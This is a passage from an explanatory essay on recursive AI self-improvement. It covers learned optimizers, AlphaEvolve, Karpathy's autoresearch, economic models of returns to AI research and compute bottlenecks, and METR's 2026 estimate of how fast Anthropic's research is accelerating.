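A nearly useless optimizer would normally make no progress this way, since it is as bad at improving itself as at everything else. The experiment avoided this problem with a form of population based training. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) describes the method, which trains many networks in parallel and regularly measures their performance. A network that has fallen behind can copy the weights of the best one, and the method then makes small random changes to its settings. Some random optimizers are slightly less bad than others, and copying spreads their gains.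 As with the archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine, selection let the group improve even though most attempts failed.

Progress was slow until a positive feedback loop set in and the optimizers became "rapidly more effective at training themselves". If each round's gain was larger than the last, as this implies, *k* was above one for a time. These optimizers started with hardly any capability, so a system doesn't have to be very capable to pass the compounding threshold, though it does need a working evaluator and plenty of room for improvement.

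An optimizer eventually runs out of room to improve, however. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent of the best performance its architecture allows, and each round of self-training doubles the ratio of its current performance to the improvement still possible. Its performance rises to 2 per cent, then 4, 7, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84 and 91. *k* starts at about 1.9, drops below one by the time the optimizer passes the halfway mark, and keeps falling. The first five rounds alone would look like runaway growth, although performance could never exceed 100 per cent. The self-trained optimizers could change their weights but not their architecture, their practice tasks or the copying procedure, so they had a ceiling of this kind too.

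*VeLO* (2022) describes the largest learned optimizer, built to test whether more computing power would raise the ceiling on performance. Training it on many kinds of network took 4,000 TPU-months, or 333 years on one of Google's AI chips. According to its developers, VeLO was more than four times as fast as a tuned Adam on half of a set of test tasks, and more than 16 times as fast on 14 per cent.

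If VeLO were four times as fast on half of all training and no better on the rest, it would cut computing time by 37.5 per cent. It would then save as much computing time as its own training used once people had applied it to work that would otherwise take about 10,700 TPU-months. Large laboratories use far more than that. But an outside evaluation, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), tested VeLO on a standard set of benchmarks and found that it did not reduce training error faster than competing optimizers, and did not necessarily find better solutions. VeLO also requires the number of training steps to be set in advance, and the evaluation found that this number needed tuning for each problem. An optimizer that doesn't save time on new problems never makes up for the computing time used to train it, however well it did on the problems its developers chose.

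### The evidence in 2022

AI researcher Beren Millidge surveyed this record at the end of 2022 in *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*. He used the same model of *k* as Yudkowsky and asked what machine learning could add to arguments that had mostly relied on evolution and general computer science.

Millidge's main evidence came from scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's error falls as it gets more data and computing power. The error falls very slowly. In one early formula for language models, the error is proportional to computing power raised to −0.05, so doubling the computing power reduces the error by only 3.4 per cent. Millidge inferred that *k* is below one for a system that improves only by getting bigger. He acknowledged that nobody knows how much a given drop in error helps a system to acquire more computing power. If a 3.4 per cent drop made a model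 twice as useful to paying customers, it could easily finance the next doubling. The argument also doesn't cover systems that find better designs.

He had little to report on better designs. Researchers had tried architecture search and learned optimizers, but as far as he knew, no automatically designed method was in widespread use. He said language models were getting good at writing code and might soon write better tools for machine learning. He urged people to measure the returns as soon as possible. Small models might be enough for this, because scaling laws had held steady over many orders of magnitude.

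Millidge also observed that the returns depend on the problem. In noughts and crosses, extra intelligence is worthless once a player can force a draw. The DARTS search space is similar, since even random search finds nearly the best architectures in it, whereas the space of all programs is more like an unsolved game. He also expected *k* to vary with a system's level of intelligence, so a value measured at one level might not hold at another.

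His claim about widespread use was fair at the time but is now out of date. Lion appeared two months later, and Google has since begun to run its data centers partly on AI-written code. Some of the measurements he asked for now exist, including some that show shrinking gains from self-rewriting agents. He guessed, with 65 per cent confidence, that models fine-tuned repeatedly on their own output would show diminishing returns. That fits the general pattern of those measurements, though they concern scaffolds rather than fine-tuning.

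### AlphaEvolve

The change came from using language models to propose candidates. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that evolves programs much as the searches for Primer and Lion did, but those searches changed programs at random, while AlphaEvolve has Google's Gemini models write the changes. The user provides a problem description, a starting program and an evaluator. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, AlphaEvolve then takes some of the better programs so far, has the models write altered versions, scores these, and repeats. A fast Gemini model contributes many ideas, and a slower, stronger one contributes fewer but better ones.

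AlphaEvolve's search space is even wider than AutoML-Zero's, since it can change whole codebases. But a random change in AutoML-Zero usually produced a program that did nothing useful, while AlphaEvolve's changes come from a language model trained on a huge amount of human code, so most of them at least make sense. The model in effect narrows the search to a small, promising part of the space for each new problem, which people did by hand in architecture search. The knowledge still comes from people, but they no longer have to supply it separately for each search.

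By May 2025 Google was using several of the results:

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Result |
|---|---|
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers | Recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing power on average |
| A matrix multiplication routine used in training Gemini | 23 per cent faster, which cuts training time by 1 per cent |
| FlashAttention, a routine that Transformers use | Up to 32.5 per cent faster |
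| An arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips | Fewer unnecessary bits, in a chip then still in development |

AlphaEvolve also improved a procedure that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. Starting from a bare outline of a program, it designed many of the procedure's parts over 15 successive changes. The resulting procedure found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in 20 per cent.

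Systems like AlphaEvolve don't need Google's language models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of this type that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The system also performed well for its cost with freely available models.

People remain heavily involved, however, because they define the goal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had forgotten to specify only when they saw the first results. An automated system could perhaps take over this work too, but it would need a way to recognize when a high-scoring program is not what anyone wanted.

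### What a 1 per cent saving adds to the next round

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and helps train them faster, so it is part of a real self-improvement loop.

The first limit is the routine's share of training time. A routine that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 18.7 per cent less time. Since this speed-up cut training time by 1 per cent, the routine must originally have accounted for about 5 per cent of it. AlphaEvolve could have saved no more than that, even by making the routine instantaneous. A second speed-up of 23 per cent would save only about 0.8 per cent of the original training time, because the routine would already be taking less time.

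Google could use the time saved to search for further savings. Training that takes 1 per cent less time leaves room for 1 per cent more work on the same chips. If Google used all of it for further searches, and searching 1 per cent longer found 1 per cent more savings, a round that would have saved 1 per cent would save 1.01 per cent. The first saving would therefore add a hundredth of its own size to the savings from each later round. After a hundred rounds, these additions would together equal the first saving, provided that the searches kept finding as much as before.

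Google could instead train a slightly larger Gemini. By the scaling formula above, 1 per cent more computing power lowers the model's error by 0.05 per cent. Such a model seems very unlikely to write noticeably better routines.

A loop this weak can still be very profitable. Suppose a search costs $50,000 and takes 1 per cent off a training run that costs $100 million. The $1 million it saves would pay for 20 more searches, and if each of those also saved 1 per cent, the savings would grow explosively. This doesn't happen because few routines take up 5 per cent of training time and can still be made 23 per cent faster. Halving the training time would take 69 separate savings of 1 per cent. Because the constraint is the supply of such routines, more money would not raise *k* very much.

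The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve cuts the time needed to optimize such a routine from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. An update a year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's fast memory, a job that had taken people months. If a round takes days instead of months, the loop runs much faster even when each gain is small. But only this stage of the work is faster, and a new Gemini model still takes far longer than two days to train.

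Gains outside Google were much larger. According to the 2026 update, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models, and the software company Schrödinger made its models of molecular forces about four times as fast. Google's engineers had worked on Gemini's training code for years and had presumably removed most of the waste before AlphaEvolve achieved its 1 per cent gain there, while Klarna's code probably had more left. The larger gains therefore don't show that AlphaEvolve itself had improved.

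AlphaEvolve has also become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. But when Google Cloud made it generally available in July 2026, the company still reported a 1 per cent saving in Gemini's training time, the same figure as fourteen months earlier. This is only weak evidence that the gains on that task had levelled off, because companies don't always publish their latest numbers.

### Autoresearch

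In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, published a much simpler system called autoresearch. A coding agent repeatedly edits the program that trains a small language model, runs the training for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent made about 700 attempts in two days and found 20 changes that helped.

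Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model. His project *nanochat* tracks how long a machine with eight GPUs needs to train a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The agent's changes cut the time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11 per cent, an average of a little under 0.6 per cent per change. Testing on a second, larger model mattered because a search that keeps the best of 700 noisy results will keep some changes that scored well only by luck, and those would have added nothing.

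The agent's work can be compared directly with what people had done to the same program in the weeks before:

| Change | Who made it | Hours to match GPT-2 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 29 January | People | 3.04 | |
| Larger model and less precise arithmetic | People | 2.91 | 4% |
| Larger batches of training text | People | 2.76 | 5% |
| A better set of training text | People | 2.02 | 27% |
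| First round of autoresearch | Agent | 1.80 | 11% |
| Second round of autoresearch | Agent, with a hint from Karpathy | 1.65 | 8% |

The agent beat two of the three human changes in two days. But the largest gain, 27 per cent, came from replacing the training text. The agent could not have found this gain by running longer, because the text was outside its search space. In the version of autoresearch that Karpathy published, the agent may edit only one file and the text is fixed.

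The second round saved three-quarters as much as the first, which gives a *k* of about 0.75. This probably overstates what the agent could do alone, because Karpathy changed the instructions between rounds. He told the agent to look for ideas in another project where people compete to train a small model as fast as possible, and some of the changes that worked came from there.

Hardly any of this fed back to the agent. The agent was tuning a model much smaller than itself, as Kahn points out, and a better small model doesn't make the agent smarter. The agent benefited only from faster training. At the 12 per cent higher speed, it could have fitted about 785 equally informative experiments into two days instead of 700. If they had succeeded at the same rate, it would have found 22 improvements instead of 20.

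Critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered automated machine learning, which companies had used for years. He replied that the old architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. The agent can do all of this, but its work in the first round was closer to the critics' description, because it mostly adjusted existing settings. It began to add new pieces of architecture in the second round, after Karpathy had told it where to look.

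The AI company Prime Intellect saw the same pattern in about 10,000 runs of a similar contest, in which the model, its architecture and the training text were fixed. Its agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed fresh records set by people to keep improving. One agent kept stopping, while another kept going but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. Although the agents could in principle have written any optimizer, they searched a much smaller space around methods that people had already published, and their returns diminished until someone outside extended that space.

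Language models can go beyond known ideas, as AlphaEvolve did when it found a new method of multiplying matrices. The evaluator is one likely reason for the difference. A computer can check instantly and with certainty whether 48 multiplications give the right matrix, but a five-minute training run only roughly measures how good a training method is, and it favours methods that start fast. Li and Talwalkar had run into this problem with their four best architectures. The one from DARTS ranked last after 300 passes through the training text but second after 3,600. A radically new method is especially likely to look bad before anyone has tuned its settings, and an agent that keeps only what helps within five minutes will discard it.

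## Diminishing returns to AI research effort

An improvement can take more work than the last one and still arrive sooner if the amount of work people do each month grows faster than the difficulty. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes this point about industries where research effort has risen while research productivity has fallen. AI complicates this because better AI can itself supply more research. The compounding threshold then depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. Economists can estimate this from the years when people did nearly all the work.

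### The returns parameter

The returns parameter, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency (how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do) doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use *r* to ask what would happen if AI automated all AI research while the number of chips stayed the same.

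They imagine one AI researcher that writes a paper a month. Its first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. Later doublings allow four, then eight. The table shows what happens if each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, or one and a half times as many.

| | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at work | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
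| Papers needed, if the number triples | 2 | 6 | 18 | 54 |
| Months taken | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| Papers needed, if the number rises by half | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| Months taken | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Improvements get harder to find in both cases. When the number of papers triples with each doubling (*r* = 0.63), difficulty grows faster than the workforce and progress slows. When it rises by half (*r* = 1.71), the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and an infinite number of doublings would take eight months in total.

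If *E* is cumulative effort and *S* is software efficiency, then in suitable units *S* = *E*^*r*. Doubling *S* requires multiplying *E* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. But the research workforce is proportional to *S*, so it has also doubled, and each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last. Successive doublings therefore get faster if *r* is above one and slower if it is below one. If *r* is exactly one, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential.

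Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Eth and Davidson calculate that the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days if *r* = 0.7, and 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days if *r* = 3. With *r* = 3, the whole infinite series of doublings would take 82 days. In practice, *r* would fall as software approached physical limits, so the doublings would eventually stop.

Even in the slow case, software efficiency doubles five times in 300 days, a 32-fold gain. Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. An *r* below one rules out runaway growth, but it still allows a year of very fast progress by systems that can already do all AI research.

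The test is also strict because it uses percentages. At *r* = 0.5, gains stay constant in absolute terms, which already meets the looser version of the compounding threshold.

### Estimates from human research

Researchers can estimate *r* without waiting for AI to do the research. When efficiency and effort both grow steadily, *r* is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, introduces new methods for estimating *r* in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Eth and Davidson collected results from Epoch AI and added rougher figures for algorithms in general and for chips.

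| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimization under simple constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of training data needed) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2022 | about 5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of Epoch's fields. Its efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, so Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for *r* implies that research effort doubled about every 12.6 months. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field, which ignores changes in their skill. Its range for *r* is 0.8 to 2.4, so even the best of these estimates doesn't settle whether *r* is above 1. The estimate also concerns the compute needed to train a system,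 whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run one.

In chess, with an *r* of 0.8, each doubling would take 19 per cent longer than the last. The figure for algorithms in general is much less reliable because it is calculated by dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by the 7 per cent yearly growth in American programmers and computer science graduates, hardly any of whom design algorithms. If compiler research had also grown by 7 per cent a year, the 4 per cent yearly gain described by Proebsting's Law would give compilers an *r* of only about 0.6.

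For language models, Eth and Davidson had only a preliminary analysis from Epoch, which suggested an *r* at least as high as in image recognition. They adjusted the estimates upward for two reasons. Better training combines with better scaffolds and faster ways of running a model, which might double *r*, and efficiency figures mostly miss new abilities, which might double it again. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 to account for a fixed number of chips.

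The adjustments are judgments rather than measurements, and they matter more than the data. A range from 0.5 to 2 is centered on the threshold of 1 on a logarithmic scale, so it gives almost no indication of which side AI research is on. Eth and Davidson still conclude that a software-driven explosion is "at least decently likely", but add that nobody can be confident either way.

### Separating researchers from chips

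Such estimates credit researchers with progress that growth in computing power may have caused. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and computing power has grown about as fast as the research workforce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that each year staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold, the total stock of AI chips 3.3-fold, and the efficiency of training algorithms threefold.

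Suppose researchers, chips and efficiency all tripled every year. Tripling both inputs then tripled efficiency, so *r* is one for researchers and chips together. But the figures would look the same if researchers had contributed everything and chips nothing, or the reverse. Tripling the number of AI researchers on today's chips would triple efficiency in the first case and have no effect in the second.

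Budget shares give a rough estimate of how much labor and chips each contribute to research output. In a company that allocates its budget well, raising one input by 1 per cent raises output by roughly 1 per cent times that input's share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. Extra labor alone would then have a third of the effect of extra labor and chips together. If image recognition has the same split, its *r* of 1.4 falls to 0.47 when the number of chips stays fixed. On this estimate, Eth and Davidson should have divided their range by three instead of two, giving about 0.3 to 1.3.

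### The compute-bottleneck objection

The spending calculation assumes that extra labor stays equally useful however much of it there is. Critics of a software-driven explosion doubt this, because researchers who think a thousand times faster would still have to wait for the chips to finish their experiments. Economists usually express the problem with a formula known as constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights, it is

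*R* = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

where *R* is the pace of research, *L* is research labor and *K* is computing power for experiments, all measured relative to today. The number *ρ* (rho) determines how well one input can replace the other. If *ρ* is one, they are perfect substitutes. As *ρ* approaches zero, *R* approaches the square root of *L* × *K*, so labor always helps, though less than proportionately. If *ρ* is negative, there is a limit. As *L* grows, *L*^*ρ* shrinks to nothing, and *R* approaches 2^(−1/*ρ*) times *K*.

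Davidson discusses this formula in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. With *ρ* = −0.2, a thousandfold increase in labor would speed up software progress about 10 times, a millionfold increase about 24 times, and an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers only about 30 times. Once the pace stops rising, diminishing returns slow growth, whatever the value of *r*.

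A cap of 30 would still allow very fast progress. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency currently doubles about every six months, so at 30 times that pace it would initially double about every six days. The cap is also very sensitive to *ρ*. It is 2 if *ρ* is −1 and about 1,000 if *ρ* is −0.1, and there is no cap if *ρ* is zero. Nobody has measured *ρ* for AI research anywhere near accurately enough to choose among these values.

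Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the most direct attempt. They gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of the formula. The method relies on changes in relative prices. If computing gets cheaper compared with salaries and laboratories shift most of their spending to it, computing and labor are probably good substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

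Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include the bottleneck in a simulation where labor grows with software while computing power for experiments stays constant. The best reply to the objection is that more efficient software also reduces the computing power experiments need. If training the same model takes half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many such experiments. In effect, experimental computing power (*K*) then grows along with labor (*L*), and the cap disappears.

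This reply fails if the most useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest models, because a fixed number of chips can run only a limited number of experiments that size. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) provides some evidence of this problem, finding that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. Cunningham and colleagues cite a related finding that algorithms for the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

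They also suggest that laboratories may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because the laboratories expected to have more chips every year, which would make the problem less serious. Researchers with a fixed number of chips would look for different algorithms, as academic groups with small budgets already do. The historical record can't settle this, since no leading laboratory has had to work with fixed computing power for long.

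Researchers can also get more out of the same chips by running small experiments and extrapolating, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers with plenty of time could check every experiment for bugs before running it and stop it as soon as the result was clear. They could also concentrate on scaffolds and prompts, which need little training, although gains from scaffolds have tended to shrink when the model stays fixed.

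Another reply is that the ratio of labor to computing power has already changed by orders of magnitude. If *ρ* were strongly negative, the scarcer input should have become a hard limit by now, and it hasn't. This is good evidence against a simple version of the formula with a very low cap, but weaker evidence about experiments near the size of the largest models, which have always been scarce.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that both sides rely on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize. In one possible experiment, a laboratory could randomly give some teams more staff and others more computing power, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that gives teams extra AI labor instead of extra people. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster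 they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### Acceleration without full automation

Eth and Davidson start from full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues instead ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. This condition could be met before full automation, or never. People may still do essential work, as long as the acceleration doesn't depend on hiring more of them.

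Suppose AI labor provides half of the research effort, in the sense that doubling it multiplies total effort by the square root of two. If *r* is 3 for total effort, it is 1.5 for AI labor alone, and progress accelerates even though people still do half the work. If AI does all of the research but *r* is 0.8, progress slows down. Full automation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for progress to accelerate. But if people do something that AI can't replace at all, their share of the effort will grow beyond half until they become the bottleneck.

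Progress accelerates if the product of three quantities exceeds one: the return to research, the effect of more capable AI on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on capability. The return to research corresponds to *r*. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about one because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs each grew about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Based on past models, doubling algorithmic efficiency appears to add about 4.5 points.

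With a return of one, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort as the last. Research effort must therefore double for every 4.5 points of capability, so the threshold is a rise of about 15 per cent a point, or nearly 17 if the rises compound. To estimate the actual rise, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from using Claude. Spread over the 16 points that Claude models had gained since early 2025, that is 9 per cent a point. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so the actual rise is probably even further below the threshold.

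That result depends on which published estimate of past algorithmic progress is right. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold a year, but the highest estimate they list is tenfold. If research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to between 7 and 8 per cent. AI research would then be above the threshold, since they calculate a figure of 9 per cent from the survey. They also think the effect of AI on research is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

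They also use their model to estimate how much of the research AI would have to do. They estimate that a point of capability makes AI labor 15 to 30 per cent more effective, and multiply this gain by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. If the gain is 30 per cent, that share would have to be about half to meet the 15 per cent threshold. If the gain is 15 per cent, even spending the entire budget on AI labor would fall just short. The calculation leaves out savings from running each AI researcher more cheaply, which could create a second feedback loop.

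The acceleration might also be brief if AI can improve only part of the training process, because the rest then limits the total gain, as it did with AlphaEvolve's faster routine. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and expect it mainly in work where testing a change takes few resources. AI might also get rapidly better at optimizing algorithms without getting better at most other jobs. In a 2026 note for METR, which evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and Whitfill write that the evidence for any one of these limits isn't overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

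### Loops through chips and money

Holding the number of chips fixed makes the software loop easier to study, but AI companies use their revenue to buy more chips, and AI can help design better ones. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyses several such loops together. Growth becomes explosive if the combined technological and economic loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

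Feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth can be strong enough together. For example, suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software makes software research 0.8 per cent faster and chip research 0.3 per cent faster, while a 1 per cent improvement in chips makes chip research 0.8 per cent faster and software research 0.3 per cent faster. If only software improved, its growth would slow, because each 1 per cent improvement would speed up software research by only 0.8 per cent. The same is true of chips. But when both improve by 1 per cent, research on each speeds up by 1.1 per cent, so growth accelerates. With many sectors, economists put these effects into a matrix, and growth accelerates when the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures their combined strength, exceeds one.

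Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, that fully automates software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The model reaches infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this outcome if task automation advances fast enough. The general condition depends only on the combined strength of the loops, so partial automation in several sectors could also satisfy it, even if no sector is fully automated.

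Feedback loops through chips and money are slower than the software loop because factories and power stations take years to build. They make an intelligence explosion more likely in the long run, but they don't imply it would happen within months.

### The time each round takes

The models so far treat improvement as continuous, but AI companies release new systems one at a time. Toby Ord (2026) shows in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this difference determines whether growth can approach infinity at a finite date, which he calls singular growth.

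Suppose a system's capability *A* starts at 1 and grows at the rate *A*². If growth is continuous, *A* becomes infinite at time 1. If the system instead adds *A*² once per round, *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. This is faster than any exponential, but *A* is finite after every round. If each round takes at least a day, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, so *A* cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the improvements are.

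Singular growth therefore requires the time each round takes, the *generation time*, to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If rounds take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, infinitely many fit into one year, and capability becomes infinite even if each round adds only one unit. If the times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total grows without limit, and singular growth is impossible. Ord's second condition, that capability must grow without bound, is mathematically easier to meet, because gains that shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on still add up without limit.

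The obvious obstacle is that the largest models take months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a thirtyfold gain, for instance, they could train a model in a third of the time with ten times as much effective computing power. Ord accepts that training times could fall a long way but thinks they would eventually reach a minimum. He considers a different path plausible, in which growth accelerates while rounds get shorter, becomes exponential at a much faster rate than before once they can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

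There is also a limit on how much research can happen at once. Ord starts from a standard growth model in which the pace of research is proportional to *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*). The exponent *λ* is below one if people working at the same time duplicate each other's work, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If labor (*L*) is proportional to *A*, growth accelerates when *λ* exceeds *β*, and the returns parameter *r* is *λ*/*β*. With *λ* = 0.7, a thousandfold increase in researchers speeds up research only 126 times. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by the economist Phil Trammell arguing that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research.

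Ord's condition doesn't mention automation, and he counts a loop as recursive self-improvement even when people do almost all of the work. But in practice, having people in the loop would prevent singular growth. If someone had to approve every new model and took at least an hour, no round could be shorter than an hour. Singular growth would need both full automation and almost instant training. Growth can be faster than exponential without either.

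His results also limit what anyone can learn from measuring the loop. Cunningham and colleagues regard whether the product exceeds one as arguably the most important thing to measure. Ord agrees that a value above one is some evidence for an explosion, but it describes only current growth, and returns could later rise or fall. Suppose a capability measure grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. In the simplest models, this acceleration would imply that the measure becomes infinite at a finite date. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, the measure stays finite forever.

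The choice of measure can mislead too. METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a person. It could become infinite just because a system stopped making mistakes on the kind of task being measured, even if the system still learned slowly or lacked other abilities.

A much weaker loop could still bring changes faster than institutions can handle. In Ord's example, AI makes research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grows. Each year would then bring as much progress as a decade did before, even though *A* never comes close to a singularity and its curve keeps the same shape.

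## Partial automation: how far AI already speeds up AI research

An AI laboratory is already a self-improving system, since its models help the staff build better models, although people still direct the work and do much of it themselves. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how strong this feedback loop had become at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

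In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3x or 3x, according to a detailed summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

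### The evidence METR could publish

The public part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on this index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method matters at least as much as the statistical noise. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

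Benchmarks are also running out of hard questions, and METR has a similar difficulty with its own tests of public models. The abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). An index built from tasks with clear answers may not reflect progress on tasks that lack clear answers.

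METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. It thought other factors had probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But Anthropic had not yet reached the full-automation threshold, because AI could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had seen signs that it might soon do so.

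Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said the information could accelerate other developers. Outsiders can therefore debate the AECI trend, but they mostly have to take the 80 per cent figure on trust.

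The result still surprised some well-informed people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### What eight times as much code is worth

The amount of code people write gives a separate estimate of the speed-up. Anthropic reported that its contributors each added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) used this figure to estimate how much AI might speed up research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, the simplest economic formula gives a speed-up of √8, or about 2.8 times. Kwa is a METR researcher, but the estimate is a personal view that some colleagues dispute.

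This figure barely changes with how well code can substitute for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers shift their time to other work, and coding falls to 17 per cent of their day. AI must then make each hour of coding 23 times as productive for them to produce eight times as much code. With the extra time for other work, the overall speed-up is 2.75. If code substitutes well, they spend 83 per cent of their time on it. AI then needs to make each hour of coding only 4.8 times as productive for the same eightfold increase in code, and the overall speed-up is 2.9.

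A line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In an early 2025 METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the eightfold increase is equivalent to a 4.4-fold one, and the speed-up is only about twofold. People also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other.

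Asking people how much faster AI makes them is also unreliable. Developers in METR's trial thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20 per cent. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for relying on a weak survey in its February risk report. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

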